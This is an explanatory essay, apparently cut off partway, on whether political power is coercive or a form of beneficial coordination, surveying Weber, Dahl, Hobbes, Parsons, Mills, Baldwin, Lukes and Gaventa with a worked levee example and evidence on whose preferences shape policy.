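# Whether political power is coercion or beneficial coordination, and what each view says about control concentrated through AI

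## What the question asks and what its main words mean

Political power is the ability to shape what a community does, including which taxes its members pay, which laws they live under, and whom they fight. Since the 1950s, social theorists have disagreed about what it is. Systems theorists, who study a society as a set of connected parts, treat power as something a society produces so that its members can act together. The best known are the American sociologist Talcott Parsons and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Their critics treat power as the means by which some people dominate others and live at their expense. Artificial intelligence has made the disagreement practical, because a government or company that can hand work to machines may need fewer people's help to control everyone else.

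The critics' view, in short, is that political power is essentially coercive. This combines three separate claims. The first is that power is coercive by definition, so influence without a threat behind it should be called something else. The second is that rule lasts only because of force, and subjects would stop obeying without the police and the army. The third is that rulers use their position to serve themselves.

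On the opposing view, "power" means people's ability to act together, rule lasts because people accept it or find it worthwhile to cooperate, and rule benefits the ruled. A person can combine claims from both views. For example, a conqueror who rules through fear may still build roads and granaries that benefit his subjects, and a king may impoverish a country whose people revere him.

Coercion here means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Coordination means bringing many people's actions into line so that they achieve what none could achieve alone. The two can occur together. A conscript army coordinates thousands of soldiers and threatens to punish those who refuse to serve. A ruler or rule has legitimacy when the people who are ruled accept that it is entitled to obedience.

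### What Weber, Dahl and Hobbes meant by power

Theorists commonly distinguish "power over", getting other people to do what one wants, from "power to", the capacity to act or bring about a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places the German sociologist Max Weber and the American political scientist Robert Dahl among those who define power as power over, and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the political theorist Hannah Arendt among those who define it as power to. Arendt's definition, the human ability "to act in concert", is the clearest statement of what power means on the coordination view. Weber's and Dahl's definitions do not quite do the same for the coercion view.

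Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The German in *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921) is "auch gegen Widerstreben", which a newer translation, quoted by Andreas Anter in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, renders as "even against resistance". A person therefore has power in Weber's sense if she would get her way were others to resist, even if they never do, though the older translation makes it sound as if they must. Weber also left the means open. Anter lists charisma, rational persuasion, threats, violence and bribery as possible means, and only some of these are coercive.

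Weber's definition of the state supports the critics less than it seems to. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. He called force the means specific to states, but added that it is neither their normal nor their only means. He also denied that sociologists can define the state by its ends, so his definition leaves open who benefits from the state.

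In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl gave a simpler definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". In one of his examples, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so it would be absurd for him to claim power over them. In another, a policeman at a junction orders drivers to turn when they would have gone straight ahead, and they turn. The policeman has power over the drivers because his order changes what they do.

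Dahl then turned the idea into a measurement. The amount of A's power over B in a given matter is the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. Suppose a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request from his teacher leaves that chance unchanged. The request gives the teacher no power over Jones's reading. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, the amount of power is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. Dahl's formula would also have counted the request if it had made Jones more likely to read the book. His list of the means a president can use on Congress includes promises of patronage and personal charm as well as the threat of a veto.

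Dahl's formula also does not require that B lose anything. James Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, points out that a conscientious teacher or parent changes what a child does for the child's own good, and so has power in Dahl's sense. Read says conflict entered later, when researchers needed a way to tell what B would otherwise have done. Most assumed that B would have followed his own preferences or interests, so they looked for power where B acted against them. This method is reasonable for finding out who wins a dispute, but it can't show whether power always involves a loser, because it excludes cases without one in advance.

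Hobbes is unusual in having written a classic sentence for each side. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he observed that one man's power hinders another's, and concluded that power is no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. If two equally strong men pull on opposite ends of a rope, neither has any power in this sense. This makes power zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always another's equal loss. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". Because that definition mentions no rival, it lets power be variable-sum, meaning that the total can grow or shrink and several people can gain at once. A few lines later, he wrote that the greatest human power joins the powers of most men, "united by consent", in a single person or body.

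Scholars explain the contrast in different ways. Read thinks Hobbes meant both sentences, and that the later one defines the word while the earlier one describes what happens when people compete where trust and enforceable law are weak. Sandra Field, in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that Hobbes revised his account between his early and late texts, and came to see an individual's power as something that social relations create. But he kept the idea that opposed powers cancel out, and by the second part of *Leviathan* he was using it to argue for a common ruler. He writes there that a multitude in which everyone follows his own judgement will "reduce their strength by mutual opposition to nothing". This passage fits well with Read's interpretation, in which rivalry is a condition that people can get out of.

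Several recent writers treat "power over" as one form of "power to". Guido Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that a hold over other people would not be power if it did not enable its holder to do, obtain or prevent anything. Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, thinks theorists reduce all social power to power over because they follow Weber in assuming that power must be able to overcome resistance, and so overlook the people who help. On his analysis, a person's social power is a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, and either group may be empty. A general, for example, overcomes the enemy's resistance because his own soldiers obey him.

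### A levee for ten households

Hobbes's multitude wastes its strength because nobody coordinates its efforts. A small invented example shows exactly what the problem is and what a ruler can add and take away.

Ten households live beside a river that floods. Each can pay 10 towards a levee, and each payment improves the levee enough to give every household, whether or not it pays, protection worth 3. Each payment of 10 therefore produces protection worth 30 in total. If everyone pays, each household gets protection worth 30 for its 10, a net gain of 20.

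A household that pays spends 10 and gets 3 back from its own payment, so it loses 7 whether or not the other nine pay. If the other nine pay and it does not, it nets 27 instead of 20. It is then a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit without paying towards it. The other households can do the same sum, so nobody pays, there is no levee, and all ten net 0. This outcome is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing what they do while the others keep to it. Dahl's drivers on the right-hand side of the road are also in an equilibrium, but one that suits them. A driver who switches sides alone risks a crash, so the drivers need no threat to keep to the right, whereas the households need one to make them pay.

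A promise to pay would not help much, since each household would still have the same financial reason to break it. Hobbes saw that a man has no reason to give up his freedom of action unless others give up theirs, and that people need some assurance that others will do their part. His one answer that did not depend on punishment by a ruler was that people who break their agreements cannot expect others to let them stay in a group formed for common defence. Expulsion may work for a band of allies, but a household that breaks its promise can't be excluded from a levee's protection, because the levee keeps water off everyone's fields.

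Now suppose someone gains the ability to fine households that do not pay. The fine is a sanction, meaning a reward or punishment attached to what someone does. Any fine above 7 makes refusing cost more than paying, so all ten households pay and each nets 20. No one is ever fined, so counting fines would reveal no coercion, even though every household pays because of the threat. The households might also have voted unanimously for the fine, since each goes from netting 0 to netting 20, so people can willingly set up a power that then coerces all of them.

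Finally, the person with the power to fine becomes a ruler who demands 25 from each household and spends 10 of it on the levee. Each household pays 25 for 30 of protection, a net gain of 5. The ruler keeps 15 from each household, or 150 in total. Enforcing this takes a larger fine than before. A household that refuses to pay saves 25 and loses only 3 in protection, so the fine must exceed 22. The table compares this case with some others and leaves out the cost of collectors and guards.

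| Arrangement | Each household nets | Ruler keeps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levy of 10, all spent on the levee | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Levy of 25, of which 10 spent | 5 | 150 | 200 |
| Levy of 35, of which 10 spent | −5 | 250 | 200 |
| Levy of 25, nothing spent | −25 | 250 | 0 |

The levy of 25, of which 10 is spent, is coercive because the households pay for fear of the fine. It is also beneficial, since each household is 5 better off than with no ruler and no levee, and self-serving, since the ruler keeps three quarters of the gain. A critic would be wrong to conclude from the fine that the households must be losing, and a defender would be wrong to conclude from the dry fields that nobody is being coerced.

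Coercion and benefit are separate questions, as the other rows of the table show. Every levy depends on a threat, but the result for a household ranges from a gain of 20 to a loss of 25. Dahl's measure gives each of these rulers the same amount of power, 1, because every household pays if the fine is large enough and none pays otherwise.

The table also helps with the zero-sum question. The total is 200 in all three arrangements that produce a levee, so people who compare only those will see a contest in which whatever the ruler gains, the households lose. The total is lower in the first row, so people who compare having a levee with having none will see a joint achievement. Some theorists would reply that these are gains in welfare, and that power is different. The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin, quoted by Read, held that two states may both grow richer while one state's gain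 in power remains the other's loss. The households have acquired a master, but also the ability to hold back a river. Sociologists would call that ability collective power, and the ruler's power over the households distributive power.

### What evidence bears on each claim

Observation can't settle what "power" means, so a definition has to be judged by the questions it lets people ask. Rainer Forst, in *Noumenal Power*, notes that if every power relation is domination, legitimate uses of power become hard to identify. Arendt's definition has the opposite problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that it excludes power in Weber's sense, which is imposing one's will on others. Either definition partly decides whether power is beneficial before anyone has looked at a government. It is safer to use "power" for both power over and power to, and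 to say "coercion" when a threat is meant.

Testing the claim about survival requires cases in which the threat weakens, because fear and acceptance are hard to tell apart while the threat is in force. Weber warned that people may fake loyalty out of opportunism or submit because they see no acceptable alternative. If the fine lapsed and the households kept paying, they would have some reason other than fear, perhaps habit or a belief that the ruler was entitled to the money. Philosophers disagree about whether authority needs threats at all.

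Weber also thought that rule involves "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", but he set the minimum low, since a calculated interest in obeying is enough. He described rulers who can drop all pretence of legitimacy because they and their bodyguards share an interest against helpless subjects. Their standing with the guards still matters. Evidence about a ruler's survival therefore has to cover both the people who obey and the people who make them obey, since a ruler may hold the first group by fear and the second by belief or pay.

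Testing the claim about benefit means comparing the levy with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide the answer. The levy of 25 leaves each household 5 better off than it would be with no levee, but 15 worse off than it would be under an honest collector who took 10. Historians can sometimes find the first comparison in places or periods without a working government. The second is harder to establish because it requires some reason to think an honest collector was available.

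Whether the ruler serves himself depends partly on how much he takes and how much of it he spends on the people who paid. It also depends on his motive, which is harder to determine. A ruler who cares only about his own income may still build the levee, for instance because households would leave a flooded valley and he would lose their payments. A generous ruler would act much the same way in that situation. The two would act differently if they could stop spending on the households without losing anything.

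## Mills and Parsons on the power elite, 1956 to 1963

Many American social scientists of the early 1950s believed that business, labour, farmers and other organised groups kept one another in check, so that nobody ruled the country. C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University, thought this was true only of less important decisions. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) argued that a small group of people at the top of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the federal government made the most consequential decisions, such as dropping atomic bombs on Japan and going to war in Korea.

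Mills traced this to the growth of the three institutions. Two or three hundred giant corporations had come to dominate an economy that once consisted of many small businesses. The federal executive had taken over powers that used to belong to the states. The armed forces, small before the Second World War, had become the most expensive part of the government. The three depended on one another, since corporations sold weapons to the military and military plans affected the whole economy. Their leaders therefore had good reason to coordinate, though Mills did not think they were conspirators. Coordination was easy because many of them came from similar families and schools, and some moved between the institutions, as when a retired general joined a company's board.

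Below the power elite, Mills placed a middle level of Congress and interest groups, which bargained over smaller matters and often reached deadlock. At the bottom was a public that took its opinions from the mass media and had few organisations of its own. Mills expected to find bargaining in Congress, so to refute him a critic would have to show that it extended to war, peace and the overall direction of the economy.

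Mills called people powerful if they are "able to realize their will, even if others resist it", which is almost Weber's definition. But he did not think the elite relied mainly on threats. In lectures in 1957, he distinguished coercion from authority, which people obey because they think it justified, and from manipulation, in which people do not notice that anyone is directing them. He criticized political power because of who decides and who gains, and he did not need to claim that force holds the system together.

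Domhoff, a sociologist who has also studied the American power structure, calls *The Power Elite* the first full-scale study of its kind by a sociologist using modern theory and methods. He adds that Marxists criticised the book as vigorously as liberals and conservatives did. They objected that Mills did not start from class struggle and thought the state could act independently of the owners of capital. Scott (2017) writes in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis* that Mills found the idea of rule by a capitalist class plausible but thought researchers had to test it.

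### Parsons's reply of 1957

The Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons reviewed the book in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957), disputing both Mills's facts and his idea of power. On the facts, he thought Mills had treated the heirs to great fortunes and the salaried executives who by then managed most large companies as one group. He also thought Mills had mistaken the prominence of generals in the early Cold War for a lasting change, and had neglected the parties, the courts and the professions. Parsons was a liberal who saw the United States as a pluralistic democracy, and Scott notes that these objections resemble those of Dahl and other political scientists.

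Parsons's objection to Mills's idea of power was more original. He said Mills had a "zero-sum" concept, in which power is only a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing another from doing so. Read credits Parsons with introducing the terms "zero-sum" and "variable-sum" to the study of power. Parsons compared power to wealth. Wealth has to be divided, because one family's house cannot also belong to another, but someone also has to build the house. Likewise, he argued, a society has to produce power before anyone can hold a share of it. He described power as a capacity to mobilise a society's resources for goals to which the public has made, or may make, a general commitment.

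According to the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, Parsons in the same essay distinguished distributive power, which A has over B, from collective power, which A and B have together and can use over a third party.

Parsons was right that Mills wrote mainly about distributive power. But as Read points out, this does not disprove Mills's claim that a small group was gaining power at the expense of everyone else. The comparison with wealth shows why. Suppose a country's output doubles from 100 to 200, while the income of its richest families rises from 10 to 120. Everyone else's income falls from 90 to 80, even though wealth is variable-sum and the country has produced more of it. If power behaves like wealth, a society could become more capable as a whole while most of its members lose power.

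Read adds that power could shrink overall while an irresponsible elite gains, so a variable-sum theory can describe oligarchies and dictatorships as well as democracies. Parsons could not determine whether the United States had a power elite by redefining power, because the answer depended on facts about the country. He also made two separate claims, that societies produce power and that they use it for collective goals. Mills could have accepted the first and still objected, as Anthony Giddens and Steven Lukes later did, that so-called collective goals may belong to only one section of society.

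### What Parsons meant by power in 1963

Parsons developed the comparison with wealth into a full theory in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), which Read considers still the most fully developed case that power is variable-sum. Parsons first complained that writers such as Dahl used "power" for nearly every way of getting results, from bribes to good arguments. He wanted the word to name one specific mechanism, as "money" names one specific means of getting goods.

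Parsons defined power as a "generalized capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations". The obligations must be legitimate because of their bearing on collective goals, and people must expect a penalty for refusing. Suppose the ten households by the river accept that each owes 10 for the levee, and expect a fine if they do not pay. A collector who tells them to pay is exercising power in Parsons's sense, but a robber who takes the same 10 at knifepoint is not, because the households have no legitimate obligation to pay him.

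Parsons made this exclusion deliberately. He wrote that getting someone to comply "simply by threat of superior force, is not an exercise of power", and acknowledged that most political theorists would disagree. If illegitimate threats do not count as power, then all power is legitimate by definition, so we cannot infer from his theory how many governments rule by fear. His definition also does not require that people benefit. A ruler who levies 25 and builds nothing would still have power over households that sincerely believed they owed him the money for a common purpose.

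Parsons then treated power as one of four ways to get another person to act. Two of them change the person's circumstances, by offering a benefit or threatening a loss. The other two work on the person's intentions, by giving reasons to act or pointing out that refusal would be wrong.

| Way of getting someone to act | Example with a household that has not paid | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement: offering a benefit | Offering grain in exchange for the payment | Money |
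| Coercion: threatening a loss | Announcing a fine for not paying | Power |
| Persuasion: giving reasons | Showing how high the last flood rose | Influence |
| Activation of commitments: appealing to a duty | Reminding the household that it promised to help its neighbours | Commitments |

The last column lists what Parsons called generalized media, which, like money, let people deal with each other without settling each case separately. With money, a farmer who wants shoes can sell her wheat to anyone and pay the shoemaker in cash, so she does not need to find a shoemaker who wants wheat. The political scientist Baldwin (1971), in *Money and Power*, traces the political version of this idea to Parsons and his collaborator Karl Deutsch. They saw it as political barter when citizens support a ruler in return for a specific decision, such as a bridge in their district. In a more developed system,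 citizens give the government general support, and it takes general responsibility for governing, including decisions that some of its supporters dislike. Parsons thought a complex political system could not work by barter.

Although Parsons grouped power with coercion, he denied that it ultimately rests on either force or consent. To explain how force and consent fit together, he compared force to a reserve of gold. When a government promised to exchange its banknotes for gold, most people never asked for any, because they could spend the notes. A government likewise keeps its police and soldiers in reserve, and most people obey most orders without seeing either. If it had to use force to carry out every order, it would run short, like a bank whose customers all wanted gold.

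Parsons thought the value of money depended partly on the metal behind it and partly on people's confidence that the economy would produce things to buy. He thought power likewise depended partly on citizens' confidence that their obligations served goals they shared and partly on penalties, because an obligation that people could ignore without penalty would not be binding. In the levee example, a household may think the levy fair and still refuse to pay if it expects the other nine to get away with refusing.

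### How leaders create power in the way that banks create credit

If leaders could use citizens' support only for the particular purposes for which it was given, the amount of power would never grow. Parsons explains how it grows by comparing it to the way banks create money. In Baldwin's example, someone deposits $10 million in a banking system that must keep 20 percent of each deposit in reserve. The first bank keeps $2 million and lends $8 million. The borrower spends the loan, and whoever receives the money deposits it in a bank, which can then lend 80 percent of it. The table shows the steps in millions of dollars.

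| Round | New deposit | Kept in reserve | Lent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 1.28 | 5.12 |
| All later rounds | 25.60 | 5.12 | 20.48 |
| Total | 50.00 | 10.00 | 40.00 |

Depositors now have $50 million in their accounts, which they can all regard as their own money. The banks hold only $10 million in reserve, so they can pay every customer who asks on an ordinary day, but not all depositors at once.

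In Parsons's political version, votes and other kinds of support are the deposits. Voters do not tell leaders exactly what to do with them and can withdraw them at the next election, much as bank customers must wait for the bank to open. Leaders "lend" this support by committing the community to things that voters never specifically authorised, such as a new public agency whose officials can give orders that nobody could give before. The voters still have their votes. Like the banks, the leaders have made more commitments than they could meet if everyone called on them at once.

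Baldwin thinks this is perhaps the most provocative part of the theory, but he corrects Deutsch and others who developed it, because they wrote as if a bank could lend more than people had deposited with it. In the example, total loans are $40 million and total deposits are $50 million, and the process stops as soon as borrowers or the people they pay keep their cash at home. Political leaders likewise cannot lend support they do not have. For power to keep growing, the people who receive authority or benefits must put their own support back into the system. American labour unions did something like this in the 1930s, when they gained legal protection for organising and then campaigned for the government that had provided it.

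Parsons's own example of power creation was the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's expansion of the federal government's role in the economy during the Depression. In Read's summary, a widespread feeling that "something ought to be done" makes people ready to accept new obligations. This allows leaders to add to the total supply of power, but only if they go beyond their established duties.

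Power can also shrink, as credit does in a bank run. Depositors lose confidence and all ask for their money at once, and the credit system collapses even if the banks' loans were sound. Parsons described McCarthyism as a political "deflationary spiral". In the early 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies accused officials, teachers and others of communist sympathies, often on little evidence. Once citizens doubted the loyalty of officials in general, officials could no longer count on people to accept their decisions without proof of loyalty. On Parsons's account, McCarthyism reduced the total amount of power as well as changing who held it.

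Parsons also allowed for power inflation, in which leaders take on more commitments than they can carry out, so that each commitment is worth less. Baldwin uses police uniforms to explain how inflation differs from the growth of credit. If everyone wore one, the uniform would no longer get a real policeman much obedience. But if the number of policemen rose only as fast as the population, each might keep as much power as before. New money causes inflation only when it outpaces the goods for sale, and new authority presumably works the same way.

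Parsons's account allows for the zero-sum contests that Mills described. In an economy with no net new investment, one person can become richer only if another becomes poorer, although everyone still benefits from the factories and roads that earlier investors built. Parsons thought politics could work the same way when leaders and citizens merely followed routine. One party's gain would then be another's loss, while both still relied on institutions that earlier leaders had created. He therefore treated zero-sum power as a special case of variable-sum power, which answers Mills better than denying that such contests occur.

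### Whether power resembles money

In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, the French sociologist Chazel (1964) rejected Parsons's comparison of power with money soon after Parsons published it. Chazel objected that Parsons had made power a symbol and a tool of exchange, and had made it necessarily legitimate. In his view, power is a concrete capacity that rests on the control of force, and it exists before anyone recognises it in law. A conqueror's army can collect taxes on the day it arrives, whatever the inhabitants later think of the conqueror. Parsons could reply that this is not power, but he would then need another word for what the conqueror has and another theory of how it becomes legitimate.

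Chazel also argued that money is an instrument people use within relationships, whereas power is a relationship between a superior and a subordinate. A customer who pays a baker does not become the baker's superior, and the baker can then spend the same coin. A private who obeys a sergeant doesn't receive the authority to give orders to someone else. Comparing power to money seems more natural in an election than in an army, because voters give officials something the officials can use.

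Baldwin made a similar objection from within American political science. He wrote that most theorists of power had come to treat it as a relation between people, distinct from the resources that produce it. An army is a resource, and the power it brings depends on whom it faces and what its commanders want. Baldwin therefore compared political power with purchasing power, the ability to get someone to sell. Money gives people purchasing power, but an honest face or goods to barter may do so too. He thought the closest political equivalents of money are the symbols of legitimate office, such as badges, titles and uniforms. For example, a man in a stolen police uniform can direct traffic until he is discovered.

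These symbols lack one of money's most important features, a common measure of value. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one for every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to express all values in terms of a single good. That good, or something measured against it, can serve as a general means of exchange only after they have agreed. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as dollars, but politics has no accepted rate for converting one into the other. Baldwin therefore concluded that political exchange is closer to barter than Parsons believed.

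Baldwin's argument is a problem for Parsons's claims about the total amount of power, because without a common unit nobody can add one group's gain to another's loss. The New Deal gave federal agencies and unions new power, but it took some away from employers, who lost much of their freedom to dismiss workers for organising. Parsons could call the result a net addition only if he knew that the gains were larger. McCarthyism poses the same problem, since McCarthy gained power for several years while the officials he attacked lost some.

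People can still compare total power when everyone's power moves in the same direction. Baldwin gives the example of Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who have no power over each other while they live on separate islands. When Friday moves to Crusoe's island, each may gain some power over the other. If Crusoe then handcuffs himself to Friday, both gain more power because each can pull the other about. These examples show that power is not always zero-sum, and they don't depend on a theory of political money.

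Baldwin used them to argue that Parsons had "solved" a problem that did not exist, since Dahl and the other political scientists whom Parsons accused of zero-sum thinking could describe mutual gains. Baldwin admitted that he had not examined Mills's writings, so this part of his argument does not address the original dispute between Mills and Parsons.

Baldwin was especially critical of Parsons's comparison between force and gold. Parsons had called force the most "intrinsically effective" means of coercion, and his remarks on gold implied that it gave money at least part of its value. Baldwin said most economists considered this view of gold wrong. By the time he was writing, gold had not been legal tender in the United States for decades, yet Americans still accepted dollars. Gold's usefulness depends on what people think of it, and Baldwin believed the same was true of force. He objected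 that Parsons encouraged readers to treat force as the foundation of every other kind of power, whereas Chazel thought Parsons made force too secondary.

Baldwin also doubted that a political equivalent of money would be good. A policeman's authority covers a narrow range of matters, so he cannot use it to decide a lawsuit or choose his neighbour's job. Membership of the ruling party in a totalitarian state is more like money because it works almost everywhere, and may bring power over people at work, in shops and at home. Parsons thought complex societies need generalised power, but limits on what each office can do may be one way citizens protect themselves.

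Read finds another weakness in how Parsons compared power to wealth. Parsons treated wealth as available to individuals and groups as well as to society as a whole, but he treated power as belonging only to the whole. He explained how a government might become able to do more, but not how this affects the power of a household, a class or a party. Read compares him to an economist who can measure the growth of national income but can say nothing about the income of a typical household. Parsons's citizens entrust power to the government and then obey it, but the subjects of an oligarchy could do the same. His theory therefore can't be used to tell whether Mills was right about who held power.

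### Whose preferences become American policy

Later researchers examined Mills's claim by comparing what Americans at different incomes want with what their government does. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample about a proposed policy change. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who had higher incomes than nine tenths of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

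The support of middle-income Americans alone predicted which policy changes the government would adopt. But when Gilens and Page also accounted for the support of affluent Americans and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income support fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were 0.76 for affluent Americans and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of affluent Americans favoured, and about 45 percent of those that four fifths favoured.

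Middle-income people often got what they wanted because they often wanted the same things as the affluent. The correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Gilens and Page argued that getting one's way like this is not influence. Their reasoning matches Dahl's example of the man who tells drivers to keep to the side of the road they already use.

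But the same overlap makes it hard to separate the two groups' effects. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), used simulated data to argue that the method was likely to underestimate the influence of the middle. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), searched the original data for cases in which the two groups' majorities disagreed about a proposed change. The majorities agreed in about 90 percent of cases. In the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

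The government adopted about 19 percent of the changes that only the poor supported, compared with about 38 percent of those that only the middle or only the affluent supported. But counting wins treats a narrow majority like an overwhelming one, and on the 185 disputed questions, support among the affluent and the middle differed by only about 11 percentage points on average. The reanalysis is strong evidence against the idea that middle-income Americans nearly always lose to the affluent, but weaker evidence that the two groups have equal influence, because they seldom disagreed enough to test it.

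Researchers have since found similar patterns outside the United States, though they differ about the size of the gap. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, in *Not Just Money* (2021), found that German policy also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely, even though private donations matter less in German campaigns. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), compared many countries and found that the rich had a slight advantage.

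These findings bear only indirectly on Mills's argument. The 90th percentile includes many doctors and middle managers, whereas Mills wrote about the few people who run the largest institutions. Most of the survey questions concern legislation of the kind he assigned to the middle level of power. A president's decision to go to war counts as one policy among 1,779, if a pollster asked about it in time, and secret plans do not appear at all. The surveys record what people wanted but not how they came to want it, and Mills believed that much of the public took its opinions from media it did not control.

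## Giddens, Lukes and the question of whose goals power serves

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought Parsons had left out the most important question, how people come to share their values and goals. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Giddens accused Parsons of being as partisan as the writers he criticised. He argued that treating power as always serving collective goals obscures two facts: binding decisions often serve only one section of society, and the most radical conflicts grow out of struggles for power. Parsons could have discussed both under a name other than power, but Giddens thought he mostly set them aside.

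Parsons began with goals that a society already had and asked how it gained the power to pursue them. Giddens replied that the goals may themselves result from bargaining between unequal parties. Suppose three of the ten households by the river have lent seed to the other seven. The three want a levee line that protects their own fields and leaves two poorer households outside. The debtors do not dare to object, and after some years everyone, including the two households outside, thinks of the line as the village's choice. When the collector demands 10 from each household, he has power in Parsons's sense. But the creditors' success in fixing the line does not count as power in that sense, because no shared goal existed yet. Parsons defined power as legitimate, so anyone who suspects that the powerful rigged the goal cannot use his term to describe the rigging.

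Giddens also thought that Parsons and his best-known opponent, the German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, were arguing about the wrong thing. They disagreed about whether common values hold a society together. Giddens wanted to know how such values form and what keeps people agreeing on them. A critic of Parsons can accept that most Americans share certain values and still ask who taught them those values.

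### The three faces of power

American political scientists had been having a related argument about cities. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter described a city of half a million people in which a small group of leaders settled the major issues and most residents had no voice. Dahl complained in 1958 that neither Hunter nor Mills had examined a series of actual decisions. He proposed a test, which the political theorist Steven Lukes sets out in *Power* (2005). A researcher must first identify the supposed elite, then find important decisions on which it wanted something different from everyone else, and then show that it regularly won.

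Dahl used this approach in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied urban renewal, public education and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals succeeded, who blocked others' proposals, and who lost. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered in *The Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had looked only at questions that came up for decision, and that people also have power if they can keep questions that threaten them from coming up. Bachrach and Baratz called a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's interests a "nondecision". The powerful may smother a demand before anyone voices it, keep it away from the body that could act on it, or wreck it when officials carry it out. A ruler on the riverbank could let the households vote every year on whether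 to pay 24 or 25, but never on where the money goes. A researcher who counted votes might find that the households won half the time, and miss the ruler's control over what they voted on.

Read responds that every political order keeps some possibilities off the agenda. A government committed to racial equality can tolerate racist speech, but it cannot treat a return to racial hierarchy as one more proposal to consider. Bachrach and Baratz themselves noted that a bias in the rules can benefit a clear majority. Showing that someone controls the agenda therefore establishes that they have power, but not whether that power does harm.

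Bachrach and Baratz still required some sign of conflict. They told researchers to presume that people agreed with the existing arrangements if nobody had a grievance, even a private one. In the first edition of his book, in 1974, Lukes argued that this missed the most effective use of power, which is to stop people from having grievances at all. Those who control information, schooling or the mass media can influence what other people believe and want, until those people see their own position as natural or even good for them.

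Lukes found examples in Dahl's own book. In early nineteenth-century New Haven, both the populace and the patrician families believed that the patricians were entitled to govern, and Dahl wrote that modern leaders also shape voters' preferences. Parsons held that people's acceptance of their obligations makes an order an exercise of power. Lukes added that the powerful may have produced that acceptance.

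### Silence in an Appalachian valley

The best-known attempt to find all three faces in one place is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), which Read considers perhaps the most perfectly realised work in the debate. Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky–Tennessee border, where a British-owned company had bought most of the land in the late nineteenth century and still held it in the 1970s. The coal made money for people elsewhere, while many residents were poor. Gaventa wanted to know why they seldom protested and why they sometimes did.

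Some of the company's and coal operators' power was easy to see. When miners in the region struck in the early 1930s, the operators broke the strikes with the help of local officials. Other issues went unraised because people were afraid to raise them. A family that rented its house from the company and depended on the mines for work could lose both by complaining, and local politicians rarely made an issue of the low taxes on the company's land. Gaventa also described how power shaped people's beliefs. The company's founders had promised to bring progress to a region that outsiders called backward. After repeated defeats, many residents came to expect defeat and stopped thinking they could change who owned the land. He argued that these effects build on one another, since people who never take part in politics get little chance to work out what they want from it.

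Gaventa tried to tell resignation from contentment by looking at what residents did when the balance of power shifted. In the 1970s, with some support from outside the valley, they began to organise over land, housing and strip mining. This suggests that many had not been content before. The evidence is not conclusive, because outside supporters may bring new ideas as well as new resources.

The silence could also arise without anyone exercising power. The political scientist Keith Dowding warns against what he calls the "blame fallacy", the belief that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. Free riding alone can keep a group from acting, as it did with the ten households before they had a ruler. Dowding calls some groups, such as capitalists, "systematically lucky", because they get what they want from the way society is arranged, without having to act.

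Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that powerful people often create these difficulties or make them worse. In the United States, employers who illegally dismiss union organisers face only mild penalties, and a company can usually outlast its workers in a dispute. In the South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining with black workers against mining companies. Both sides have a point, as the evidence from the valley shows. As Dowding would say, the company's profit from the residents' silence does not show that the company caused it. A tenant's fear of eviction is much better evidence that it did, because the company could evict him and he knew it.

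### How anyone could know people's real interests

Lukes's third face depends on the claim that people would want something else if others had not influenced them. Nelson Polsby, who worked in the same tradition as Dahl, had already pointed out that if a researcher can tell workers what their real interests are and put any disagreement down to "false consciousness", nothing the workers say or do can prove the researcher wrong.

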